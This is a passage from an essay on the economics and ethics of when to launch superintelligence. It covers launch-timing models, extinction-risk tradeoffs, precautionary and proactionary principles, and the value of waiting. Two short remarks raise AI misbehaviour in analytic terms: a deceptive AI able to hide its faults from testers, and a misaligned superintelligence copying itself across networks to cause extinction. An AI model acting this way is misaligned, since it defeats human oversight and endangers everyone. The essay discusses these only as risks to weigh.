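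Suppose civilisation faces a background hazard of h a year. As in the model for people now alive, the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a proportional rate k. A failed launch ends civilisation, while a successful one makes it safe for good. If the launch happens after t years, the chance that civilisation survives the wait and then the launch is

e^(−ht)·(1 − p₀·e^(−kt)).

Let P be the launch risk at a given moment. Waiting one more year lowers it by about kP. But there is also a chance h that civilisation ends during the year and loses a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. The gain and the loss are equal when kP = h(1 − P), so the risk at which to launch is

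P* = h/(h + k).

The formula for people now alive was P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), where m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly chances of death before and after launch. Binder's formula is the same, except that it uses civilisation's hazard instead of a person's chance of death, and this hazard falls to zero after a successful launch.

A person's annual chance of dying is about 2.5 percent, far higher than the 0.1 percent chance of extinction in Binder's example. With that extinction risk and k = 0.1, P* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, it takes ln(0.5/0.0099)/0.1, or about 39 years, to fall to P*. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, P* is about 9 percent and the wait is 17 years. If only people now alive count, P* is 19 percent and the wait is 9.5 years.

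The next table shows what each of these launch dates would mean for both groups, assuming the same starting risk of 50 percent and the same rate of safety progress throughout.

| Wait before launch | Launch risk by then | Chance that a person now alive lives to see a successful launch | Chance that civilisation reaches one, at a hazard of 0.1% a year | The same, at a hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
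| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9.5 years | 19% | 64% | 80% | 73% |
| 17 years | 9% | 59% | 89% | 77% |
| 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% | 67% |

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent, moving from the 9.5-year wait to the 39-year wait raises civilisation's chance of a successful launch by 15 percentage points but lowers the chance that a person now alive will live to see one by 27 points. A person who cared only about living to see a successful launch would choose an immediate launch with a 50 percent risk of extinction over the 39-year wait. Every row uses the same estimate of the technology's danger, so these differences don't come from disagreement about the technology.

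The disagreement is smaller if the background hazard is high. At 1 percent a year, the 9.5-year wait gives civilisation a 73 percent chance of success, only four percentage points below the maximum. Someone who thinks that nuclear war or engineered pandemics are very likely to end civilisation soon can therefore support a fairly early launch without favouring the present generation.

Slower safety research also widens the gap, which makes the choice of whom to count far more important. If researchers halve the launch risk every year, the best time to launch is after 3.9 years for people now alive and after about 8.4 years for civilisation at a hazard of 0.1 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, people now alive do best with an immediate launch at a 50 percent risk, while civilisation does best by waiting about 170 years.

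Binder's model also shows that the unused starlight matters little. If the future will last a billion years, each year of delay wastes about one billionth of it, which affects the calculation as much as an extra hazard of one in a billion a year. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year is a million times larger. Even if wasted starlight were the only loss from delay, the best wait in the worked example would be about 177 years. Bostrom's 10 million years is the longest delay that a percentage point of safety would justify, but nobody would need to wait that long if safety research kept reducing the risk by 10 percent a year.

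A government that mainly fears for its own survival might use a higher hazard than humanity as a whole should. If it expected a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it would be willing to launch at a risk of 9 percent. If a new safety technique cut the launch risk from 20 to 5 percent, the government might launch immediately, but the best date for humanity, at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, would still be about 16 years away.

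### How much extinction risk faster growth is worth

In Binder's model, only survival matters. Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. A journal published the paper in 2024.

In his first model, society can use advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society should continue until the expected loss of life outweighs the extra consumption. To compare the two, Jones uses the value that people place on a year of life. In the United States this is about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. Let v be this ratio, g the growth that a year of AI use brings, and δ the yearly risk. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

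δ·v ≤ g.

With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, society should stop when v reaches 10. The ratio v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar becomes less useful to them and they have more to lose by dying. How soon society should stop therefore depends on how quickly the usefulness of an extra dollar falls.

Economists measure this with a number that they also call γ, although it applies here to consumption and not to years of life, as it did in Bostrom's model. Jones's utility function, which gives the value of a year lived at consumption c, is

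u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ is 1. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, however rich people already are. Above 1, utility has a ceiling, ū, that not even infinite consumption could exceed.

With γ = 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, so society should use AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never use AI for any of these values of γ, because v is already 6, above the new g/δ of 5. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

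The model also implies that rich and poor people will disagree. Someone with very little gains much more from each increase in consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble.

In his second model, the risk comes all at once, as in Binder's. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the yearly chance of death either stays at 1 percent or falls to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy. The planner also counts people born in the future, with a discount rate of 1 percent after allowing for births. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which this planner would choose AI over never having it.

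| γ | Growth of 10%, same mortality | Growth of 10%, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth alone justifies very little risk, but longer lives justify much more. Extra consumption counts for less and less as people get richer, while a chance of living longer can directly offset a chance of dying. At γ = 3, nearly all of the 27 percent in the last column comes from lower mortality. The planner discounts the future at 1 percent plus the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent and makes the future a third more valuable. That gain alone justifies a 25 percent risk of losing everything. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy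 institute, that the size of this effect was a surprise.

His strangest result comes when the planner gives more weight to the distant future. If AI brings infinite consumption but no fall in mortality, the acceptable risk at γ = 3 drops from 2.6 to 0.9 percent because there is more to lose, which agrees with Bostrom's 2003 argument. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent.

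The 91 percent figure depends on a questionable assumption about population. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and all those extra people matter to a planner who barely discounts the future. In his second example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles and then stops growing, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. But if the world could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births. Total years lived would stay the same, and a planner who simply added up those years would accept no extinction risk for longevity. Living people would still benefit, so the result may depend more on their interests than on those of future generations.

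Jones's cut-offs are also limited, like the 97 percent in Bostrom's now-or-never model, because they compare having AI with never having it. Jones says it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, and to apply his calculation once that work can make no further progress. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He accepts that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the cut-offs.

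Houlden (2024), in an extension also called *The AI Dilemma*, added the option of pausing to make AI safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. The code had found the best choice among similar options rather than the best overall. With the error corrected, pausing is optimal in some cases.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised April 2026) considers a wider range of outcomes. In the best case, a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy that grows about as fast as computing hardware improves, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. In others, humanity dies out, either immediately after AI takes over or much later. Growiec and Prettner find that a realistically cautious planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might reject the technology if the risk could not be brought to zero. The planner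 accepts large gambles only if the benefits of consumption have no ceiling, which Jones also found when AI brought wealth but not longer lives. Even without a ceiling, Growiec and Prettner's planner would pay heavily for safety, so the case for more alignment research is more robust than the case for any particular launch date.

### Whether growth can shorten the dangerous period

Jones assumes that a society without advanced AI is safe from extinction. If existing technology is already dangerous, standing still has a cost, and faster progress might make humanity safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop this argument. They first suppose that the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard at that level. The total hazard over all time is then

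X = ∫ δ(A)/(dA/dt) dA,

and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator because a world that advances faster spends less time at each level. If the hazard never falls close enough to zero, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. If it does fall far enough, faster progress makes X smaller.

Faster progress may increase risk for the next few years but reduce it overall. A world that stopped advancing would face today's level of risk every year until a catastrophe happened. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. The risk might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again.

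They then argue that the hazard might eventually fall even if every new technology is dangerous, because societies can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. Poor societies give up little because they badly need the consumption. As they grow richer, they give up more, since extra consumption is worth less to them and their future is worth more. The hazard therefore rises and then falls as technology advances, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In their model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1, meaning that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

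In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and civilisation has a 65 percent chance of surviving. If the world jumped ten years ahead in every technology, it would skip ten years of hazard and its chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A permanent doubling of the speed of progress would halve the total hazard summed over time and raise the chance of survival to about 81 percent, even with no change in safety policy. The numbers are illustrations more than forecasts, because some of the settings, including the date of the peak, were chosen to make the curve easy to see.

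The argument is much weaker for the launch of superintelligence, where most of the danger comes from taking a new step. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and find that speed can raise or lower it. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of catastrophe however quickly it arrives, speed does not change the total risk. If introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them in turn, speed raises the total risk, unless it also leads governments to take enough extra precautions.

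Their result about speed also requires that all technologies advance together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve only with time, so faster progress elsewhere doesn't help them. Accelerating only the dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. The same problem arises in Binder's model. Suppose the world would launch after 39 years at a risk of 1 percent, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Bringing everything forward by ten years, including safety research, would improve civilisation's chance of success by about one percentage point. Bringing forward only the launch would avoid the same ten years of background hazard but raise the launch risk from 1 to 2.7 percent, leaving civilisation worse off.

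This work therefore supports accelerationists less than its main result suggests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, because one of the main ways growth helps in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner. They mention Andreessen's manifesto and say their paper offers no reasons to think society should never give up much consumption for safety, if that is his view. They also assume that governments choose safety policy well, and a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result.

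In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader of an early draft objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Wealth would then lead to safety only if countries also solved the problem of rivalry. Another reader, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, questioned whether a world at low risk should hurry towards a very high peak in risk. Permanent stagnation would still end in catastrophe eventually, but if the present risk were small enough, there might be centuries to find a safer route.

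*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a revised, more specific claim that once some risky technology exists, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which there is again a tradeoff between wealth and safety. People who want to slow down the most advanced AI can accept this, since a general case for growth does not show that AI capabilities are advancing too slowly compared with everything else.

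### How much the long wait depends on its assumptions

The 39-year wait in Binder's model depends on the background hazard staying at 0.1 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on the history of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals, that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. So almost all of the hazard comes from people, and it could change quickly. Bostrom expects it to rise as other powerful technologies appear. If it started at 0.1 percent and grew by 5 percent a year, the best wait would shorten from 39 to about 26 years. If it shrank by 5 percent a year, the wait would lengthen to about 78. Measures that make the world safer without superintelligence, such as better defences against pandemics, are therefore a reason to take more time over developing it.

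The model also assumes that a successful launch removes the background hazard completely. Let h₁ be the hazard that remains afterwards. For a planner who wants civilisation to last as long as possible, the launch point becomes

P* = (h − h₁)/(h + k).

If superintelligence only halved a hazard of 0.1 percent, the launch point would fall to about 0.5 percent and the wait would rise to 46 years. If it didn't reduce the hazard at all, only benefits other than survival could justify a launch that carried any extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner describe some worse scenarios, in which humanity survives the arrival of a misaligned AI but dies later, when the AI learns something new or gains a new ability. In those cases, a launch that seemed successful would still leave humanity facing a new hazard.

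The value of safety also depends on the hazard that remains after launch. With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, civilisation can expect to last about another 1,000 years, so removing one percentage point of immediate risk saves about ten years of expected future. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, it saves only one year. Harris summarises a similar argument by the philosopher David Thorstad, that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If a high level of danger never ends, there is not much future to protect, though people often treat such danger as evidence that the future deserves priority. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years requires a later hazard of no more than about one in a billion a year. His argument for safety is therefore strongest for people who believe that humanity can reach near-perfect security, perhaps with the help of superintelligence.

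A long wait is also pointless if safety research stalls. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, but stops falling at 5 percent because researchers can't learn more without building the system. In Binder's model, the planner should launch when the risk reaches that level, after 23 years, because each further year adds background hazard without making the launch safer. But a planner who counts all generations needs much less progress to justify waiting. With a starting risk of 50 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent, waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than 0.1 percent a year. For people now alive, the figure was a little over 2 percent.

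Very large futures create a different difficulty, because tiny changes in probability can outweigh many present lives. If a century of settled space contains 10^38 lives, an action that makes such a century more likely by one part in 10^30 is worth 100 million lives in expectation, more than the number of people who die in a year. Few people would give up saving everyone who will die this year for so small a chance, and nobody could estimate that chance reliably. Bostrom accepts this kind of reasoning when he writes that even the slightest effect on the probability of settling space outweighs any effect on its timing.

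One can argue for a longer wait without such extreme numbers. Binder's model uses no estimate of how many people might live in the future, and the choices in the table involve differences of several percentage points. The model treats a failed launch as a total loss, which people who would welcome AI successors may dispute. Someone can reject astronomical calculations and still think that humanity's survival matters as much as the survival of those now alive. Suppose they give equal weight to an individual's chance of living to see a successful launch and to civilisation's chance of reaching one. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent, the best wait is between 16 and 17 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 10 percent.

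## Deciding before the evidence is in: precaution, proaction and the value of waiting

The timing models need a launch risk, a background hazard and a rate of safety progress to give a launch date, and nobody can measure these for superintelligence. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can put a probability on each outcome, from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses AI as a possible case of uncertainty in the 2024 article *‘We simply do not know’*. He asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and doubts that anyone has grounds for picking a number.

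Sunstein points out that regulators who know only a range of probabilities can still act when every value in the range favours the same decision. Suppose experts agree only that launch risk is between 5 and 15 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. In Bostrom's basic model for people now alive, launching becomes the better choice once the risk falls to about 19 percent, so the whole range favours launching today. In Binder's model for all generations, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the threshold is about 1 percent, so the whole range favours waiting. A better estimate would not change the decision about launching today in either model, but it would help a planner using Binder's model decide how long to wait.

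Estimates of the risk from superintelligence range from very small to near-certain catastrophe, so no single decision suits all of them. Several philosophers and lawyers have proposed rules for making decisions in such cases.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental and health policy, where governments often waited for proof of harm and acted too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, which had caused severe damage before scientists established its link to lung disease.

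Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a weak version of the precautionary principle. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, it means a government could not refuse to require safety tests merely because nobody had proved the systems dangerous. It does not settle whether the government should pause development, or how much safety is worth.

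A group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on a stronger version at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), their statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity instead of on the public. It also calls for an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including no action. An AI company would then have to show that a system was safe before going ahead, which is close to what supporters of a ban want. But the statement does not specify what would count as showing this. A company might be able to argue that the risk of launching was below 1 percent, but nobody could prove that it was zero.

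Other versions lie between these. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes two that the legal scholar Richard Stewart identified. One requires a margin of safety, so an AI company might have to stop well below the capability level at which tests find danger. The other requires the best available technology, so every company might have to use the best known safeguards unless it could show that its system posed no appreciable risk.

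Sunstein accepts the weak version as a truism, though a useful one. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its dangers were certain. He rejects the strong version because it "leads in no direction at all." Every policy creates some risk to health or the environment, and so does doing nothing, so requiring regulators to prevent all such risks would rule out every option, including inaction.

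Superintelligence is a clear example of this problem, because both launching it and never launching it could cost billions of lives.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, they assume nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery addresses the same habit, since people rarely count death from old age among the harms of delay. But these biases do not all favour caution about AI. No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, so the danger may come to mind less easily than it should.

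### Planning for the worst case

One way to defend the precautionary principle is to apply it only to catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in a 2006 article using the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If people have no idea how likely each outcome is, B seems the sensible choice.

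Maximin is a poor rule for everyday decisions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid the risk of getting 5 rather than at least 6. Gardiner therefore restricts the rule to cases that meet three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose anything else. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

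Superintelligence meets two of these conditions fairly well. Extinction is unacceptable to nearly everyone, and estimates of its probability differ too much to rely on. People disagree about whether the threat is realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, writes that all scholars of the subject seem to require a realistic possibility of harm rather than a far-fetched fantasy. Yudkowsky, Amodei and Bostrom would say that AI meets this requirement, but Andreessen would disagree.

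The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. If most people would refuse even a small risk of death for a much longer life, as Haggstrom predicts, they may care little enough about the gains to meet it. A patient with two years to live probably cares a great deal about them. Someone who counts future generations loses little if the launch comes 30 years later, but may lose most of the future's value if it never comes.

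Maximin also helps little in choosing a launch date. The worst outcome is the same whether the launch is today or in 2060, so the rule can only recommend never launching, or waiting until extinction is no longer a realistic possibility. Gardiner's version also seems to need a precaution that reliably prevents catastrophe, which Steel makes explicit when he restates the conditions in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. A halt in one country would not reliably prevent catastrophe, because other countries could continue. Even a worldwide halt would leave the danger of nuclear war.

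Steel points out that other writers base precaution on minimax regret, a rule that can contradict maximin. Regret is the difference between what people get and the best they could have got in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, people have 40 years left without superintelligence, 1,400 if a launch succeeds and none if it fails. The largest possible regret is 40 years for launching, if the launch fails, and 1,360 years for never launching, if a launch would have succeeded. Under minimax regret people should therefore launch immediately, whereas under maximin they should never launch. Neither rule uses the probability of failure, so each gives the same result whether that probability is 1 percent or 99 percent.

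Both Sunstein and Steel report the criticism that Gardiner's restricted rule is trivial, since everyone would prevent a possible catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing. Sunstein also worries that a society facing 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend so much on removing one of them that it could no longer deal with less terrible but very likely harms. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive under four conditions.

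Sunstein still sees a role for maximin, which he finds most reasonable when one option has a much worse worst case than the other and the cautious choice does not give up very large gains. He also thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example. But he warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. On his terms, a permanent ban would therefore be much harder to defend than a delay that keeps most of those gains.

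### Precaution in proportion to the threat

Steel keeps the precautionary principle but lets people adjust how much evidence it requires, how serious the harm must be and what precaution they take. He argues that the precaution should be proportionate to the threat, which he judges by two tests. The consistency test requires that the rule used to justify a precaution not also forbid it. The efficiency test requires people to choose the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test.

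The consistency test rules out some simple arguments for a ban. A rule against any policy that might lead to extinction would forbid both launching superintelligence and permanently banning it, because under a ban humanity might die out in a pandemic that superintelligence could have stopped.

A rule with a threshold does better. Suppose it forbids any policy that exposes civilisation to more than a 1 percent chance of extinction. If the launch risk is 20 percent, the rule forbids a launch today. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, it allows a five-year delay, which carries a risk of about 0.5 percent, but forbids a fixed delay of 50 years, which carries a risk of almost 5 percent. If the background hazard were 1 percent a year, the rule would forbid both an immediate launch and any delay much longer than a year. Steel makes the general point that thresholds do not prevent contradictions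 when the precaution is itself dangerous enough to cross them.

The efficiency test then favours the least burdensome delay that provides the intended protection. If six months of testing would make people as safe as a ten-year moratorium, the government should choose the testing. But Steel also says that comparing burdens must not turn scientific uncertainty into a reason to delay precautions endlessly. A company could not postpone all safety measures until researchers had worked out exactly which was least burdensome.

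Superintelligence can therefore meet Steel's conditions, but only if the background hazard is low enough and the delay does not create a comparable danger, such as by letting a less careful developer take the lead. His approach suits temporary limits better than permanent ones and allows different precautions for training, internal use, release and irreversible authority. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* finds that the criticism about paralysis applies especially when officials use the principle for high-level yes-or-no decisions.

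Sunstein suggests that regulators match their response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. But with superintelligence, strong evidence may arrive too late for controls to work.

Philosophers have also tried to state precaution as an exact mathematical rule. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Rush Stewart (2024), not the legal scholar mentioned earlier, examines a rule under which people must reject whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe, and may choose either if the chances are equal. He proves that the rule conflicts with the very modest principle that making a better outcome more likely and a worse one less likely is an improvement. Suppose two plans for AI carry the same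 risk of extinction, but the second is more likely to cure cancer. The rule allows either plan, although the second is clearly better.

Supporters could avoid that problem by using benefits to break ties. Stewart shows that a second version, without the clause about ties, conflicts with other principles of choice. His results hold even when people cannot compare all the probabilities or all the outcomes, so supporters cannot answer them simply by saying that the principle was meant for deep uncertainty.

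### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read, Douady and colleagues (2014) want to apply the principle strictly, but only to harm that could spread through a whole system and that nobody could reverse, such as human extinction. They call such harm ruin, and argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis does not work for it because nobody is left to enjoy later gains.

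Repetition is central to their argument. If a gamble has a probability p of ending in ruin, the chance of surviving n such gambles is

(1 − p)^n.

The chance of surviving a series of gambles that each carry the same risk, however small, approaches zero as the number of gambles grows. If the risk is one in 1,000 each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 gambles is about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 5,000 is below 1 percent. A person who considers each gamble separately might accept all of them, because each looks safe enough.

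A misaligned superintelligence would meet the conditions about spread and irreversibility, since it could copy itself across computer networks and cause human extinction, which is permanent. Whether the point about repetition applies depends on how superintelligence arrives. If companies released 50 increasingly capable systems, each with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving all of them. A developer who assessed only the next system would miss most of this danger.

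If one successful launch made civilisation permanently safe, as in Binder's model, launching would be a single gamble, while waiting would mean taking a new gamble every year. A background hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives civilisation the same 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years. The reasoning about repeated risks can therefore support an eventual launch if it removes more danger than it creates, but it doesn't support launching before easy safety work has reduced the risk.

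Past uses of this argument are a reason to apply it with some care. Taleb and colleagues thought genetically modified crops met their conditions. Sunstein now considers that example badly out of date, along with an older argument that used maximin against nuclear power. He does not think these cases refute the general idea, but they show how easily people can apply a reasonable rule to the wrong technology.

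### Learning by building

Max More, a philosopher and transhumanist, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to precaution. It starts from people's freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Under the principle, regulators should count the benefits a restriction would prevent as fully as the harms the technology might cause. They should also treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with known dangers before hypothetical ones.

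Max More avoids Sunstein's objection because he weighs the risks of acting against the risks of not acting. But his burden of proof has the same weakness as the Wingspread statement's, which is that whoever must provide evidence loses when nobody has good evidence. The proactionary principle would then let a company launch superintelligence and the Wingspread statement would stop it, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

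More's best argument is that people can learn some things only by trying them. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions, and could not have learned the same things by being more cautious beforehand. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, More thinks the American drug regulator responded so strictly that it delayed the whole field by years. In his view, it could have required better-informed consent or extra safeguards without halting so much research.

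Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, makes a similar case about generative AI. She argues that the systems and the societies using them are both complex and changing, so nobody can list the possible harms in advance. She concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and that rules should deal with particular uses instead of AI in general. Andreessen goes further in his manifesto, calling the precautionary principle an enemy that would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire.

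People can learn from a mistake only if some of them survive it. After a bad transfusion killed one patient, doctors could treat the next one differently. More's principle allows for this difference. It permits restrictions when a harm is both severe and reasonably likely, and it takes into account how well people could adapt to the harm, which they could not do after extinction. Someone could therefore accept the proactionary principle for chatbots and driving software and still want to restrict superintelligence, if they thought the risk was large enough.

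Accelerationists can reply that people will learn from weaker systems long before superintelligence arrives. This is partly right, but nobody can learn how to catch a deceptive AI by studying models too weak to deceive anyone, and Amodei gave this as one of his reasons for rejecting a pause in 2023. The lessons also carry over only if stronger systems fail in similar ways, and a company that corrects every fault its customers report may still know little about a system that can hide its faults.

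### What it is worth to wait and see

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knew how valuable it would be if left alone. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. All three showed that people should demand more from an investment they cannot undo than from one they can, because an irreversible choice gives up the option value of waiting, which is the value of being able to use what they learn later. This holds even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

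This example uses invented numbers. A system has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Building it now is worth +100 if it is safe and −1000 if it is dangerous. Never building it is worth zero, and waiting subtracts 10.

| Choice | If the system is safe (95%) | If it is dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1000 | 45 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, and build only if safe | 90 | −10 | 85 |
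| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | 90 | −1010 | 35 |

Waiting raises the expected value by 40 if it reveals whether the system is safe, and lowers it by 10 if it reveals nothing. If waiting has probability q of revealing the answer, its expected value is 35 + 50q, which is higher than the value of building now when q is above 20 percent. Two people who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether to wait, because one expects the delay to produce information and the other does not.

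Real tests are less reliable than the one in the table. Suppose that after waiting, researchers have a test that detects 80 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. The expected value of waiting is then 65.5, still much better than building now. If the test wrongly flagged half of all safe systems, it would be useless, because the company should build whatever the result. Even a system that failed the test would have only about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, and building is worthwhile in this example at any risk below about 9 percent.

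A delay can also close off options if a pause turns into a permanent ban, a form of lock-in. In the example, suppose that waiting reveals whether the system is safe but creates a 10 percent chance that nobody will ever build it, even if it is safe. The expected value of waiting then falls from 85 to 75.5. Waiting is still better than building now unless the chance of a permanent ban exceeds about 42 percent.

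These figures describe someone who is neutral about risk. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people may give extra weight to worse outcomes. One of her examples does this by squaring the probability of getting the better outcome. The 95 percent chance that the system is safe then counts as about 90 percent, and the value of building now becomes

−1000 + 0.95² × 1100 = −7.25.

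This cautious person would rather never build than build now. Waiting for reliable information is worth about 80 to them, almost as much as to someone neutral about risk. Unlike maximin, this approach still weighs the benefits. If a safe system were worth 110 instead of 100, the cautious person would rather build now than never build.

Buchak argues that policymakers who do not know how cautious the affected people are should presume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this presumption to future people who will live with climate change, and it would also apply to people who never agreed to the launch of superintelligence. Differences in caution matter most for a single gamble with very large stakes, because the results of many small gambles tend to average out. Buchak's approach does not always favour delay, because if the background hazard is high, a cautious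 person must also give extra weight to the chance that civilisation ends while it waits.

### Whether time or use reveals the danger

Two economic models of AI adoption give opposite advice because they assume that information comes from different sources. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argued for going slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, which first appeared in 2023. In their model, a new technology makes many sectors of the economy more productive but may turn out to do serious harm. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot go back to the old technology. Society does not know at first whether the harm will occur, but learns more over time.

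Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as time passes without bad news. They also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption if the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because sectors that cannot give it up will then suffer more harm later. Companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all of the damage they cause. Applying the same tax or restriction to every sector would help but would generally not produce the best result.

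Joshua Gans's 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his model, regulators discover harms when people use AI in the real world. Slow adoption then delays the discovery of harms as well as the benefits, so it is generally better to adopt AI faster and respond to problems as they appear. The case for speed is stronger if people can stop using the technology when it proves harmful.

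A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Let μ be the initial probability that a technology is dangerous, and let λ be the yearly rate at which evidence of the danger would appear if it existed. After t years with no such evidence, the probability of danger is

μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ).

Suppose μ and λ are both 20 percent. If evidence of danger would appear whether or not anyone uses the technology, ten years without any reduce the probability of danger from 20 to about 3 percent. If evidence appears only in proportion to use, and a tenth of the economy has adopted the technology, the same ten years reduce it only to 17 percent. If nobody has adopted it, the probability stays at 20 percent however long adoption is delayed.

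Whether Gans's advice suits a system depends on how much harm people suffer before they discover the problem. In the earlier example, suppose a company can release a system on a small scale and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. If the harm before withdrawal is 100 instead of 1000, the expected value of building is 90, so building is better than waiting for a perfect answer at a cost of 10. The two choices are equally good when the harm is 200. If the system cannot be withdrawn, the harm is 1000 again and the expected value of building falls to 45.

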